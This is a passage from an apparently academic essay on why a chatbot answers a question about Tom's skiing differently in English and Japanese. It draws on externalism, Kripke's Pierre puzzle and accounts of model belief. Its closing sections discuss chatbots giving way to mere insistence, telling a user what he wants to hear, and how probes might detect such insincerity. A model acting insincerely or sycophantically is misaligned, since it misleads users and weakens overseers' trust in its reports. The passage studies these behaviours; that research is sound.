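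Researchers can also ask the model to distinguish local usage from its own verdict, as the botanist can distinguish what shoppers call a tomato from how she classifies it. A model could estimate what share of Japanese speakers and of English speakers would say that Tom knows how to ski, and then give its own answer. The researchers should check the estimates against surveys that use new stories, because a recent model may have learned the published figures about Tom in training. Good estimates wouldn't be enough to show that the model follows a norm, since an anthropologist can describe a norm accurately without following it.

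The last test is stability under pressure. A speaker who follows a norm should change her answer when she gets evidence about usage and keep it when someone merely insists. Researchers could measure

D = P(change | evidence about usage) − P(change | mere insistence)

If a model changes its answer in 80% of chats when shown a survey of Japanese speakers and in 75% when asked "Are you sure?", the difference, D, is only 0.05, and pressure could account for nearly all of the effect. If the second rate is 10%, D is 0.70, and the answer evidently depends on evidence about usage.

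Nobody seems to have published results from any of these tests for knowing how. The closest work is Mizumoto and colleagues' 2024 experiment, in which the chatbots mostly gave way when challenged. But the challenges contained no evidence about Japanese usage, so the experiment can't distinguish a model that ignores the norm from one that never received any information about it.

A model that passed all these tests would still not be accountable in Brandom's sense, but its answers would depend on local usage as the botanist's do. Researchers could then check whether it still uses the "No" in its middle layers, for example when someone asks in Japanese how English speakers would judge Tom. If it does, the model distinguishes two standards and applies the local one, which is close to what Mizumoto and colleagues describe.

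### One answer everywhere, or each language's own

A developer can aim for the same answer in every language or for the answer that each language's speakers would give. Mizumoto and colleagues treat this as a policy choice and don't think it unreasonable to demand the same answer everywhere.

The best argument for that demand is that developers usually can't tell a difference in meaning from a mistake. Many known conflicts between languages, like the one between Ottawa and Toronto, are plain errors, and training that rewards agreement can remove some of them without anyone checking each case. To make exceptions, a developer would need a list of phrases whose meanings differ between languages, and very few have good survey evidence so far. Users may also need uniform answers. If a company with offices in London and Osaka asks a chatbot which employees know how to use a defibrillator, it wants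 the same list in both places.

However, giving the same answer everywhere can misinform people. Suppose a Japanese ski school asks whether Tom knows how to ski, and the chatbot says "いいえ" ("no"). The school may conclude that he has never learned how skiing is done and put him in a theory class he doesn't need. Mizumoto and colleagues add that developers already use human judgements to evaluate translations and many other tasks, which suggests that human judgements should also be the standard for how to use a phrase. Because English dominates the training text, the uniform answer will often be the English one.

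A chatbot can avoid much of the conflict over knowing how simply by saying that Tom has studied skiing but can't ski yet. This is true in both languages and tells both the company and the ski school what they need to know. The conflict is so sharp partly because the researchers allowed only yes or no answers. If the chatbot must answer in one word, the local answer seems better when there is good evidence that the meanings differ. Otherwise, it seems better to give the same answer in both languages.

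This argument for local answers is about the meanings of words, so it doesn't automatically apply to values. If people in two countries disagree about divorce, a chatbot that agrees with each of them isn't correcting for a difference in meaning. But a chatbot that gives everyone the same opinion isn't neutral either. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, point out that consistency across languages is desirable when answers can be checked but may be a distortion when judgements depend on a society's norms.

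They tested this with GPT-4o mini, using questions from two large international surveys of values. People had rated how justifiable various actions are, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Vicario and colleagues asked the model the same questions ten times in each language used for the surveys, and calculated a model score for each country from the languages its people had answered in. They measured the distance between countries A and B over n questions as

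d(A, B) = √((1/n) Σᵢ (aᵢ − bᵢ)²)

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the two countries' average ratings on question i. They calculated this once from people's ratings and once from the model's. The model's ratings did vary by language. But the distances between Western, industrialised, rich and democratic countries and the rest of the world were generally smaller in the model's ratings than in people's. Distances within each group stayed about the same or grew slightly.

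The flattening also depended on the topic. The model's ratings of acts such as cheating on taxes were almost the same in every language, and harsher than those of most populations. On personal matters such as divorce and euthanasia, its ratings clustered around those typical of Western countries. On political violence, its ratings varied more between countries than people's ratings did.

These results come from one small model from 2024, and part of the compression may come from the method. Language was the model's only clue to the country, so it couldn't distinguish Spain from Mexico, whereas the surveys could. Still, the results suggest that answering in someone's language isn't enough to represent the views of their society.

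Models may also flatten differences by influencing how people write. Liapis and Panagopoulos cite an experiment in which AI writing suggestions moved Indian participants' writing towards Western styles. They argue that small effects can accumulate when many people take wording from the same few models, though most of the evidence so far concerns word choice rather than changes in meaning.

A simple calculation shows how this could affect Tom. Suppose that chatbots always say he doesn't know how to ski, and that each year 5% of Japanese speakers, chosen at random, adopt the chatbots' usage. After t years, the share who say that he does know how is

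0.68 × 0.95ᵗ

This falls to about 0.41 after ten years. The 5% figure is invented, and real speakers might resist the change. But if usage did shift this way, "いいえ" would become the majority answer in Japanese partly because developers had chosen it.

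## Meaning fixed by the language community

According to semantic externalism, the meaning of a word depends partly on its users and on the world. If chatbots did change how Japanese people talk about skill, the phrase in the question would therefore have a new meaning, and "はい" could be a true answer about Tom today and a false one in ten years, even if the model's weights stayed the same.

### Water, elms and arthritis

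Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that seems just like ours, except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is another chemical, XYZ, instead of H₂O. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, set the story at a time when nobody on either planet knows the difference. A woman on Earth and her twin then believe the same things about what they call "water", but the woman's word refers to H₂O and her twin's refers to XYZ. If the woman landed on Twin Earth and asked for a glass of water, she would get a glass of XYZ instead and couldn't know it.

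Putnam also pointed out that many English speakers can't tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech", she has still said something false, so her word "beech" refers to beeches. She relies on people who can tell the trees apart, an arrangement Putnam called the division of linguistic labour.

Kripke gave a similar account of names. Parents name a baby, they talk about him to friends, and the name passes from one speaker to the next. Koch's *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* quotes Kripke's example of a man who has heard of the physicist Richard Feynman in the marketplace and would have trouble distinguishing him from another physicist, Murray Gell-Mann. The man can still refer to Feynman because the chain of speakers leads back to Feynman. Kripke adds the condition that each new speaker must intend to use the name for the same person as the speaker they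 got it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to a pet aardvark doesn't meet this condition.

In 1979, Tyler Burge described a patient who has had arthritis for years and tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. He is wrong, because arthritis affects only joints, and he accepts the doctor's correction. Burge then imagined the same man, with the same bodily history, growing up among people who also use "arthritis" for pains like the one in his thigh. In that community, his remark is true. Since the man's body and brain are the same in both stories, the difference in what his words mean has to come from the community. Burge thought the man's beliefs differ for the same reason.

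### Ants, Luke and a language model

Suppose that ants by chance trace "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand, and that a friend called Luke sends the same sentence as a text message. Mandelkern and Linzen think the ants' trail means nothing, whereas Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, because Kurt Gödel proved this. Suppose also that Luke first heard of Peano when he read that sentence in a very short article. His only substantial belief about Peano is then true of Gödel but not of Peano. Luke's word "Peano" still refers to Peano, because he got it from people who used it for Peano.

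A language model could have the same article in its training text and write the same sentence. One objection, much like the one from the octopus test, is that strings of symbols alone can't connect the model to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that the strings come from people who used them to refer, and that Luke had no better connection to Peano than this. They think reference depends on whether the model belongs to a speech community as Luke does. Chatbots seem closer to Luke than to the ants because they converse in apparently ordinary ways, but Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have a decisive argument. Their claim is only about words, and they leave open whether a model itself refers to anyone when it writes "Peano".

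In another of their examples, a man named Izzy has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber, with a screen that shows text and responds to his brainwaves. If he learned to send messages such as "Get me out of here!", most people would say he had joined our speech community. This is good evidence that isolation from the world doesn't prevent reference, but weaker evidence that a model can join the community, because Izzy has a human brain and presumably wants to get out.

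Koch tries to show that models' words refer even if models have no mental states. In his view, Kripke's condition is meant only to ensure that a new speaker goes on using the name as others do. Once she has learned it, she needn't intend anything in particular each time she says it, as long as she doesn't decide to use it differently. A model can't form even the initial intention to use a name as others do, but its training ensures that it does so, because developers build models to use words as people used them in the training text.

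In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) argues that we should ask whether a model's words meet the conditions for linguistic meaning, which depends on a language that already exists. He thinks much of the debate relies on the wrong kind of theory, because philosophers ask whether the model's inner states meet the conditions for having thoughts and, if they don't, conclude that its words are meaningless. One theory he uses is Gareth Evans's account of names, in which some speakers, the producers, know the person and keep the name in use, while others only pick it up. Grindrod thinks a model can use a name meaningfully but can't be a producer.

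### Does borrowing a meaning take an intention?

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) reject this approach. They argue that words have a literal meaning only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that models can't have these intentions, so nothing a model writes means anything.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main example is Sita, who says "A bat is stuck in the window". She thinks it is the animal, but everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and assumes she means that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge her statement false, which suggests that her intention determined what "bat" referred to. Intentions also determine which variety of a language a person is speaking. For example, "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English, but in British English it may be about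 a car.

They accept that Luke can refer to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him. But they point out that Kripke required an intention to defer, so picking up a word from a community isn't enough. The intention needn't be conscious. Sita implicitly intends to talk about the animal if she has a concept of that kind of bat and that concept explains why she says "bat".

Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that a model has nothing like this. Its tokens often don't coincide with meaningful units, and its training rewards only predicting tokens. The same architecture can process amino acid sequences or the brain activity of a fish, and they doubt that a model can encode the information that its vectors represent language. They add that the string "bat" gets the same vector whichever kind of bat the sentence is about.

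That last claim is true only of the vector a model starts with. As Grindrod explains, older systems used the same vector for "bank" in every sentence, but attention replaces it with vectors that depend on the surrounding words. Mandelkern and Linzen cite a study of BERT, an early transformer, in which the vectors for an ambiguous word formed separate clusters for its different senses. In experiments with "book" and "lemon", Dumas and colleagues also found states that correspond to a concept and help determine which word the model writes. This comes close to what Hattiangadi and Schoubye themselves require of an implicit intention. They could answer that such states still have countless possible interpretations, but Kripke's sceptic would say the same about Sita's brain. Researchers will have to examine models to find out whether they have such states, since the way developers train a model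 doesn't settle it.

Others, including Koch, reply that borrowing a meaning doesn't require an intention. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever hold that a model's word refers to the main causal source of the information connected with that word in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that if a famous boxer is the main source for "Muhammad", a chatbot would be referring to the boxer even when it tells some other Muhammad his credit score. This is a problem for a theory based only on training, but Koch also allows a chatbot to pick up a name from a user's message, and then the name would refer to the customer who typed it.

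Green's *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* makes a broader argument. A person who knows no Swahili can say "Mbwa anabweka", and the words still mean that the dog barks. She needs only some sensitivity to the grammar, such as treating the first word as a noun and the second as a verb. J. L. Austin called speaking in this way a phatic act. Models are sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that they perform phatic acts and that their words have their usual meaning, even if models understand none of them. Dust that settled into the shape of the same sentence would not form words, because grammar would have played no part in how it fell.

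Green's argument covers every kind of expression and doesn't depend on anyone having held a naming ceremony for it. But Austin defined a phatic act as uttering words "as belonging to" a certain vocabulary, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye could say that nobody utters words as belonging to Swahili without intending to speak Swahili.

A text can plausibly have meaning even if nobody intended that particular sentence. A billing program that prints "Dear Mr Sato, your payment is overdue" may produce a sentence nobody has written before, but Mr Sato still has good reason to act on it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that someone wrote the template and meant it for anyone who owed money. They accept that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful, because the copier preserves what Carson meant. A language model has no template and often copies nothing, so the case that its output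 has meaning must rest on something the model preserves from its training text in general.

Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald think this is possible because models are causally sensitive to whether a text is intelligible. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that if people had written the same sentences but meant wildly different things by them, a model would have ended up with the same weights and would write the same text. So it seems to be sensitive to patterns in the text, not to meaning. They may be right about that, but the woman on Earth and her twin also say the same things about different liquids, and externalists don't conclude that the word "water" is meaningless.

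### Water and oxygen

Ostertag, in *Language Models and Externalism*, doubts that a word's history can determine its reference if that history leaves out people's attitudes. Such a history can explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not to XYZ, because people on Earth have only ever had contact with H₂O, but it can't explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not to oxygen. Every chain of use that leads back to H₂O also leads back to oxygen, because H₂O contains oxygen.

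An externalist could add that speakers defer to chemists, who use the word "water" only for pure samples. But chemists also use it for the impure water they drink, so speakers would have to defer to some of their uses and not others. Ostertag doesn't see how speakers could do this without beliefs or intentions. Even in the laboratory, what counts as water depends on the experiment.

This is a good objection to an externalism that gives attitudes no role at all. Mandelkern and Linzen could give up that version and still keep their conclusion about models. The people who established the word "water" may have settled, through their interests and intentions, that it referred to the liquid and not to one of its ingredients. A model that borrowed the word would then inherit that reference. This leaves Hattiangadi and Schoubye's doubt about whether each new user has to intend to follow the others.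 Ostertag accepts that models' words could in principle refer if models can have such intentions, or if reference doesn't require deference, as Cappelen and Max Deutsch hold. He doubts that either condition is met.

### The internalist answer

Baggio and Murphy, who locate meaning in the mind, object that the argument covers few words. The chain of uses for "Peano" leads to Peano, but they think the chains for "democracy" and "love" lead only to concepts. Other words depend on the speaker's situation, and when a model writes "here", there is no obvious place the word could refer to. They also imagine a model trained only on ant trails that happen to spell English sentences, and consider it fairly obvious that we could learn nothing about reference from such a model. Externalists can agree, since the trails have no history of use.

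Baggio and Murphy still want to be able to call a model's statements true or false. If "Peano" referred to nobody in a model-written biography, nothing in it could be false about him. They suggest that a text can be about Peano, or about electrons, without the model referring to them. The text is about whatever it would be about if a person had written it. By this test, Copilot's Japanese answer is about what a Japanese speaker's answer would be about, so one can judge it by the standard an externalist would use.

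### Tom in two languages

If externalism holds for models, each question about Tom means what speakers of its language mean by it. Copilot answered "はい" (yes) to the Japanese question and "No" to the English one, and both answers may be true if the two phrases for knowing how differ in meaning, as the surveys suggest. It seems right to Mandelkern and Linzen that models belong to many speech communities, given the variety of their training text, so one model could use each phrase with the meaning its speakers give it.

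The contents of the middle layers don't affect what a sentence means. Burge's patient is in the same inner state in both stories but says something false in one community and something true in the other. A model could likewise be in the same state when it produces an English sentence and a Japanese sentence that mean different things. Even a shared state that classified Tom as not knowing how to ski wouldn't change the meaning of the Japanese sentence.

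Copilot's answers don't determine the meaning either. If it had said "いいえ" about Tom, the answer would have been false. On this account, its Japanese "no" about the swimming student was a mistake if the phrase covers people who have only studied an activity.

A one-word answer has an especially close connection to the language community, because the phrase for knowing how is in the question and a person asked it, even though Copilot had translated it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye set aside cases like this when they discuss the word "tall", allowing that an output may be "piggy-backing" on the user's prompt. They would still deny that Copilot asserted anything. But the phrase "know how" had a meaning in these conversations, whether or not models' own words have meaning.

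It is also fairly clear which language Copilot was using, whereas with "boot" there can be doubt. If a model wrote only 手紙, which means "letter" in Japanese and "toilet paper" in Chinese, the language would be harder to identify, but the rest of the conversation would usually make it clear.

If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, neither of Copilot's answers was true or false. They argue that the text appears meaningful because readers find it useful to pretend that a competent speaker wrote it, and interpret it accordingly. They call the result ersatz meaning, and recommend the interpretation from which readers can expect to learn the most. For a ski school in Japan, this is surely the ordinary Japanese one. The school would take "はい" to mean that Tom has learned how one should ski, and it would be right about him. The dispute therefore matters more to whether Copilot said anything than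 to how people should read its answer.

### A phrase with no hidden nature

"Know how to ski" isn't much like the natural kind term "water" or the name "Peano", but Koch extends his argument to words for social kinds, such as "money" and "point guard", a position in basketball. He draws on Sally Haslanger's idea that a word can apply to some clear examples and to everything of the same type, even if nobody can say exactly what the type is.

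In both English and Japanese, the clear examples of people who know how to ski are people like instructors, who have both the learning and the ability. This raises Ostertag's problem about oxygen again. The history of the phrase in either language leads back to such people, as the history of "water" leads back to both H₂O and oxygen. It doesn't show whether the phrase applies to Tom or to Ken, who each have only the learning or only the ability.

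For externalism to support the conclusion that Copilot's two answers are both true, usage must determine what the two phrases apply to, not a hidden nature. But knowing how may have a nature that researchers could discover, as chemists discovered the composition of water. The two phrases might then stand for the same thing, since both communities first applied them to people like instructors. In that case, most speakers of one language would be wrong about Tom, just as people who thought whales were fish were wrong about whales, and Copilot's two answers couldn't both be true.

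Such a discovery is hard to imagine. We already know what Tom has read and that he can't ski, and learning more about his brain seems unlikely to settle the matter. Philosophers who think that skill is knowledge of facts are making a claim about its nature, but ordinary speakers don't seem to defer to them.

Japanese speakers also have no obvious expert to defer to, whereas Burge's patient defers to his doctor. A ski instructor can tell a Japanese speaker whether Tom is able to ski, and a linguist can tell her how most people use the phrase, but neither has the doctor's kind of authority. Researchers could test whether the community has a shared meaning by showing the survey results to the Japanese participants who said no about Tom and asking them again. If they took their answer back, the community would have a shared meaning and they had made a mistake about it. If they answered that they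 simply use the phrase differently, it may have no settled application to Tom, and "はい" may be neither true nor false.

A community can give a phrase a meaning without relying on a hidden nature or experts. Green mentions "beg the question", which used to mean only assuming a premise that is up for debate. So many people misused it to mean raising a question that it now means that too. Grammar also contributes to a phrase's meaning. If Izumi and colleagues are right, the Japanese sentence about Tom concerns how one should ski because of how Japanese forms such sentences, including many unrelated to sport. That general pattern is a firmer basis for the sentence's meaning than a vote about Tom. The 68% who said yes are then evidence of what the sentence means, but they don't make it true by outnumbering the others. The rest can be mistaken even if there is no expert to correct them.

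Green's argument about phatic acts is more useful for a phrase like this than Kripke's chains, because it doesn't require the phrase to lead back to any particular thing. It requires only that the sentence has a meaning in some language and that a speaker can produce it without fully understanding it. The British traveller in the Osaka ski shop does this when he says "はい". His answer is true in Japanese, although he would have said no in English, and the shop assistant can learn from it that he has studied skiing, whatever he thinks he has told her.

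## What a model believes when its answers conflict

Suppose the shop assistant in Osaka tells an English friend that the British traveller believes he knows how to ski. She is wrong. His "はい" was true in Japanese, but if asked in English, he would say that he doesn't know how. To report what he believes, she has to know what his words mean, infer his belief from them, and translate from Japanese to English. Kripke argued in *A Puzzle About Belief* (1979) that the last two steps can lead to a contradiction even when each seems obviously safe.

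### Pierre in London

Pierre grows up in France and speaks only French. He has heard about London and thinks it must be beautiful, so he says "Londres est jolie" ("London is pretty"). Later he moves to a run-down part of London and picks up English from his neighbours, without translating it into French. He learns that the city he lives in is called "London", and he says "London is not pretty". He never realises that this is the city he heard about in France, so he goes on saying "Londres est jolie".

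Kripke uses two principles to work out what Pierre believes:

Disquotation: anyone who speaks English normally and who, on reflection, sincerely agrees with the sentence "p" believes that p.

Translation: if a sentence is true in one language, any translation of it is true in the other language.

The French version of disquotation implies that "Pierre croit que Londres est jolie" is true, so by the translation principle Pierre believes that London is pretty. But he also assents to "London is not pretty", so by the English version he believes that London is not pretty.

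Kripke considers the possible solutions and finds none satisfactory. Pierre hasn't given up his French belief, since he repeats everything he ever said in French and insists that he hasn't changed his mind. We can't deny that he has the English belief either. If an electric shock erased his memories of his French past, he would be just like his neighbours, and we would say that he believes what they believe. But a shock that destroys memories can't give someone a new belief, so he must have had it already. If we accept that he holds both beliefs, Pierre contradicts himself, though he may be a leading logician who would never let a contradiction pass. Kripke writes that he "lacks information, not logical acumen".

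Kripke offers no solution, but others have proposed some. *Kripke's Principle of Disquotation and the Epistemology of Belief Ascription* argues that we have no principled justification for ascribing either belief to Pierre. *Translating Utterances, Reporting Beliefs* separates translating what someone says from reporting what they believe. People express their beliefs only roughly, so "London is pretty" may be a good translation of what Pierre said even if his belief is only about the parts of London he has seen in pictures. *Computational Thought Experiments for a More Rigorous Philosophy and Science* (2024) recommends talking about belief tokens (the particular beliefs in Pierre's head) instead of belief types.

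Kripke anticipated replies that change the vocabulary. He agrees that one can describe Pierre's situation completely without saying whether Pierre believes that London is pretty, but he thinks this avoids the question. His objection is fair in Pierre's case, because we are used to asking what people believe. But for a chatbot, a complete description of what it says in each language, and why, may be all anyone needs.

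### Tom in place of London

Copilot answered "No" when asked in English whether Tom knows how to ski, and "はい" ("yes") when asked in Japanese. If we apply disquotation to the English answer, we can conclude that Copilot believes that Tom doesn't know how to ski. If we apply the Japanese version of disquotation to the Japanese answer, we get a Japanese sentence about what Copilot believes. We need the translation principle to turn that sentence into "Copilot believes that Tom knows how to ski".

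If the two sentences about Tom differ in truth conditions, this step fails. The usual translation turns a true Japanese sentence into a false English one, so we can't use it to report a belief. We would have to say something like "Copilot believes that Tom has learned how one should ski" in English. Copilot can believe this and also believe, without contradiction, that Tom doesn't "know how" to ski in the English sense of the phrase. If the two sentences have the same truth conditions, the step succeeds, and Copilot has contradictory beliefs, assuming it has beliefs at all.

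Mizumoto and colleagues can't accept the translation principle as Kripke states it, because they hold that a correct translation can differ in truth value from the original. Kripke allows an exception for translators who are willing to change a sentence's content so that it serves the same purpose as the original. The usual translation of "know how" could fall under this exception, but then it wouldn't show what a Japanese speaker believes.

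Mizumoto and colleagues discuss an example from Jason Stanley. The sentence "Ana knows how to swim" is true exactly when Ana knows how to swim. This statement and its counterpart made entirely in Japanese both seem obvious. But if "knows how to" and the corresponding Japanese phrase differ in meaning, the two statements give different conditions for Ana to meet. It would then be a mistake to quote the Japanese sentence and use the English one to state when it is true.

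Kripke didn't think his puzzle arises for every pair of words. If Pierre learned "doctor" and "médecin" separately, he would conclude, if he reflected enough, that they apply to the same people. With "rabbit" and "lapin" he might not, because he could suppose that England and France have two similar species. "Know how" seems closer to "doctor", since there is no underlying species to be mistaken about. A bilingual person could compare the English and Japanese phrases by thinking about Tom and Ken. If the surveys are a good guide, she would find that the phrases don't apply to the same people, so she could answer no in one language and yes in the other without contradicting herself.

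### Where Copilot differs from Pierre

Pierre's beliefs conflict because he doesn't know that London and Londres are the same city. Copilot's conflicting answers can't be explained this way, because Copilot itself had translated the question about Tom. If the two questions mean the same thing, Copilot is less like Pierre than like a man who gives his age as 40 on one form and 45 on another, perhaps because he filled them in months apart and forgot his first answer. Copilot also didn't have access to its English answer when it replied in Japanese, because the researchers started a new chat for each trial.

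Kripke includes the words "on reflection" to exclude careless or confused answers. The researchers asked Copilot for only a yes or no, which left little room for reflection. When they pointed out the conflict and told it to think again, it conceded that it had been inconsistent, whereas Pierre stands by everything he has said. If the second round counts as reflection, we can't use disquotation to ascribe both original answers to Copilot as beliefs. But a chatbot may concede just because a user complains, which isn't reflection.

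Disquotation also applies only to a normal speaker, who uses the words in the standard way. Copilot's Japanese "no" about the swimming student makes it doubtful that Copilot uses them that way.

Kripke also draws on Pierre's history. He compares Pierre with Marie, a Frenchwoman who speaks no English and also says "Londres est jolie". Marie believes that London is pretty, so Pierre must have believed it before he moved, when he was just like her. Copilot was never monolingual like Marie, because its underlying model learned English and Japanese in the same training. Researchers could train a model on Japanese alone and test its answers about Tom, but this would be a different model with different weights, so its beliefs wouldn't be Copilot's earlier beliefs.

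### People who speak both languages

Bilingual people are a better comparison than Pierre because most of them know which words correspond. Psychologists often model a bilingual person's memory as a single store of concepts with two sets of words attached. If memory worked only this way, a Japanese–English bilingual would have one concept of knowing how and would judge Tom the same way in both languages. Her judgment would then differ from that of most monolingual speakers of at least one of the languages. In other models, a concept is a bundle of features, and a word and its translation may share only some of them. A bilingual person could then connect both phrases with learning, but only the English one strongly with ability.

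The psychologist Dan Slobin proposed that language matters in a different way, which he called "thinking for speaking". When people prepare to say something, they have to attend to whatever their language requires them to express. For example, a Turkish speaker who reports that someone fell has to choose a verb ending that indicates whether she saw it happen. An English speaker doesn't have to think about this, although she also knows whether she saw it.

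Slobin's idea suggests that a bilingual person might consider what Tom has learned when she answers in Japanese and what he can do when she answers in English, while her beliefs about him stay the same. We could check by asking her to do something that doesn't involve the phrase, such as choosing a slope for Tom. If she sends him to the nursery slope whichever language she has been speaking, then the language changes how she talks about skill but not what she expects of him.

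Mizumoto and colleagues mention Slobin among researchers who have found or proposed effects of language on thought, including thought about time, space and causes. They note that philosophers could dismiss these effects as differences in style or attention, and they think cases like Tom's are harder to dismiss because the judgements themselves differ. But if the two phrases differ in meaning, the judgements are about different things. An American and a Japanese person could agree on every fact about Tom's training and every fall he will have, so his case is good evidence of a difference in words but much weaker evidence of a difference in reasoning.

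Mizumoto's surveys compared two groups of people, so they can't show whether one person's answer would change with the language. Mizumoto and colleagues give some informal evidence in the chatbot paper, where they say that the size of the difference surprised even Japanese philosophers. They add that differences between languages often go unnoticed because most researchers, including those whose first language isn't English, plan their experiments and write their papers in English. People can evidently work in both languages for years without noticing that two phrases differ in meaning. So if a chatbot calls its two answers about Tom inconsistent, that doesn't show that it uses both phrases with the same meaning.

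Researchers could give bilingual people the stories about Tom and Ken, choosing the language of each story at random. If people's answers changed with the language, as they do between the two populations, that would suggest that one mind can hold both concepts, and a model that did the same would need no special explanation. If their answers stayed the same, that would suggest that they have a single concept, or that culture caused the original gap. If their answers changed but they took one back when they saw both, they would be treating the difference as a mistake, as Copilot did.

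### Whether a model has beliefs to report

All this assumes that a model believes something. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), Lederman and Mahowald ask whether a model has beliefs of its own, as a librarian does, or only passes on what people have written, as a library does.

Some of Lederman and Mahowald's evidence for the librarian view comes from new names. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a name for that person and give some facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who served on the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed. The text seems to be about Robespierre, but nobody had used that name for him before, so the model can't have copied the reference from its training text. On the usual account, a person introduces a name by intending it to refer to someone. If the same is true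 of a model, it has intentions. Lederman and Mahowald consider this some evidence but not proof, since one could deny that the new name refers to anyone.

Lederman and Mahowald then turn to interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs if and only if attributing beliefs to it explains its behaviour well. A good explanation has to make accurate predictions, apply in many different circumstances and be easy to use. Saying that a woman wants coffee and believes the café sells it helps us predict where she will go, whereas saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground doesn't help us predict when it will fall. Lederman and Mahowald think that belief often explains a model's behaviour well too. If we tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history, it will probably say that she reads French and holds office hours, and we can predict this much more easily from a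 belief about Lu than from billions of weights.

Inconsistency counts against explaining a model's answers by its beliefs only when there is a lot of it. If a model invents the claim that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can still predict that it will say her office is in Cambridge. But if it gave radically inconsistent answers to further questions about her, it would no longer be useful to suppose that it has beliefs about Lu, and if it did this on every subject, it would have no beliefs at all.

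By this standard, Copilot's conflicting answers about Tom are a minor matter. Suppose we asked a model 50 yes-or-no questions about him in both languages, such as whether he has skied before, whether he owns a book about skiing and whether he would fall. If 48 pairs of answers matched and the other two both involved the phrase for knowing how, we would have good reason to say that the model has beliefs about Tom and that something about the phrase explains the mismatches. If only about 25 pairs matched, the answers would agree no more often than coin tosses, and an interpretationist wouldn't credit the model with beliefs about him.

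### Four explanations of one answer

In the earlier example, a model's middle layers classify Tom as not knowing how to ski, but the model answers "はい" ("yes") in Japanese. The answer might be an error. The model might use the Japanese phrase with a different meaning, so that the classification answers only the English question. It might defer to Japanese speakers, using the phrase as they do while keeping its own classification. Or it might be insincere and say yes although it represents the Japanese sentence as false.

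These explanations predict different behaviour when researchers vary the circumstances:

| Explanation | Other people who have only studied | Good evidence that Japanese speakers now require ability | A user who clearly hopes for a no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | no steady pattern | no predictable change | no predictable change |
| Different meaning | yes | may stay yes | stays yes |
| Deference | yes | changes to no | stays yes |
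| Insincerity | depends on what suits the user | depends on what suits the user | changes to no |

An error can come from the last layers, as with Ottawa and Toronto, or from a failure to recall a fact. Kang and Kim contrast models with multilingual people, who can learn a fact in one language and state it in another. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite did worse on Chinese and Korean questions when they were translated into English, and telling it to think in the original language recovered only part of the loss. If a model gives the right answer after switching languages, it probably failed to recall the fact the first time. This test works for facts, where we know the right answer, but a different verdict on Tom could also mean that the model has switched to the other language's concept.

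A difference in meaning is hard to separate from deference because the two occur together in people. Burge's patient uses "arthritis" with the meaning that doctors give it, though he is partly wrong about the disease. Two features distinguish a deferential model: its answer depends on what it has learned about other speakers, and it can still give its own verdict when asked. The table's entry for a model that simply uses the phrase with its Japanese meaning is "may stay yes" because such a model could also conclude that other people have started to talk differently.

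A model's answer is insincere only if it depends on something other than what the model takes to be true. Suppose the owner of a ski school asks whether Tom knows how to ski, and adds that he has already told Tom's mother that he does. If the model answers yes to the owner and no to a stranger, it may be telling the owner what he wants to hear, or his message may have persuaded it. To know which, researchers would need to find out whether the model's assessment of Tom had changed along with its answer. Kripke's condition of sincerity also excludes acting, and a chatbot may be playing a part that its developer or user has given it. An actor who says "I know how to ski" on stage isn't lying, but we don't learn from the line whether he can ski.

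### Comparing what a model represents with what it asserts

Researchers look for insincerity by training a probe to separate true statements from false ones in a model's hidden states, then comparing the probe's result with the model's output. A mismatch might mean that the model produced a statement it represents as false, or that the probe is wrong.

False alarms can easily outnumber real cases. Suppose that 2% of a model's answers really depart from its inner verdict, and that a probe reads the verdict correctly 95% of the time. The probability that a mismatch is real is then

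(0.02 × 0.95) / (0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.28

Nearly three quarters of the mismatches would be mistakes by the probe. Even with an error rate of 1.7%, which the probes for Othello boards achieved, only about 54% of the mismatches would be real. The truth probes that Levinstein and Herrmann tested were much less reliable on negated statements, where some did worse than chance.

A probe for truth could still help with Tom, because it detects something different from a probe for knowing how. Researchers could train it in both languages on obviously true statements, such as "Paris is in France", and obviously false ones, such as "Seven is an even number". The probe would then learn nothing about skill from either community, and researchers could apply it to the English sentence about Tom and its Japanese counterpart.

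If the probe classified the English sentence as false and the Japanese one as true, the "はい" would match how the model represents the Japanese sentence. The "No" in the model's middle layers would then be the answer to a different question, and the "はい" would not be insincere. If the probe classified both sentences as false, the "はい" would look like an error or a lie, and researchers could try different users to see which. They would have to repeat the whole procedure with many stories because a single mismatch is often a false alarm.

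Calling whatever the probe detects a belief is a further step. *Are language models rational?* (2024) objects to the simple argument that models know that Paris is the capital of France and must therefore believe it. It argues that we may learn something from a model that merely carries the information, as we might from an encyclopedia. Even a state that represents the world need not be a belief, because beliefs are a special kind of representation with their own standards of correctness. Yetman argues that models do have representations but leaves open whether any of them are beliefs.

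It is hard to tell whether a system that learned to predict text has a belief about the world or only a prediction of what people will write. Suppose a state in the middle layers helps a model predict that an English writer will say Tom doesn't know how to ski. The prediction is correct if the writer says so, even if the writer is wrong, whereas a belief about Tom is correct only if it is true of him. On ordinary facts, such as those about Paris, the two usually agree because people mostly write what is true. To separate them, researchers need cases where most writers are wrong and the model has enough information to work out the right answer.

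Interpretationists have less trouble here. They would ask whether treating the state as a belief helps to predict what the model says and does, such as whether it advises Tom to book a lesson. If the model gives that advice in both languages, it seems reasonable to say that it believes Tom can't ski, whatever it says about whether he knows how to.

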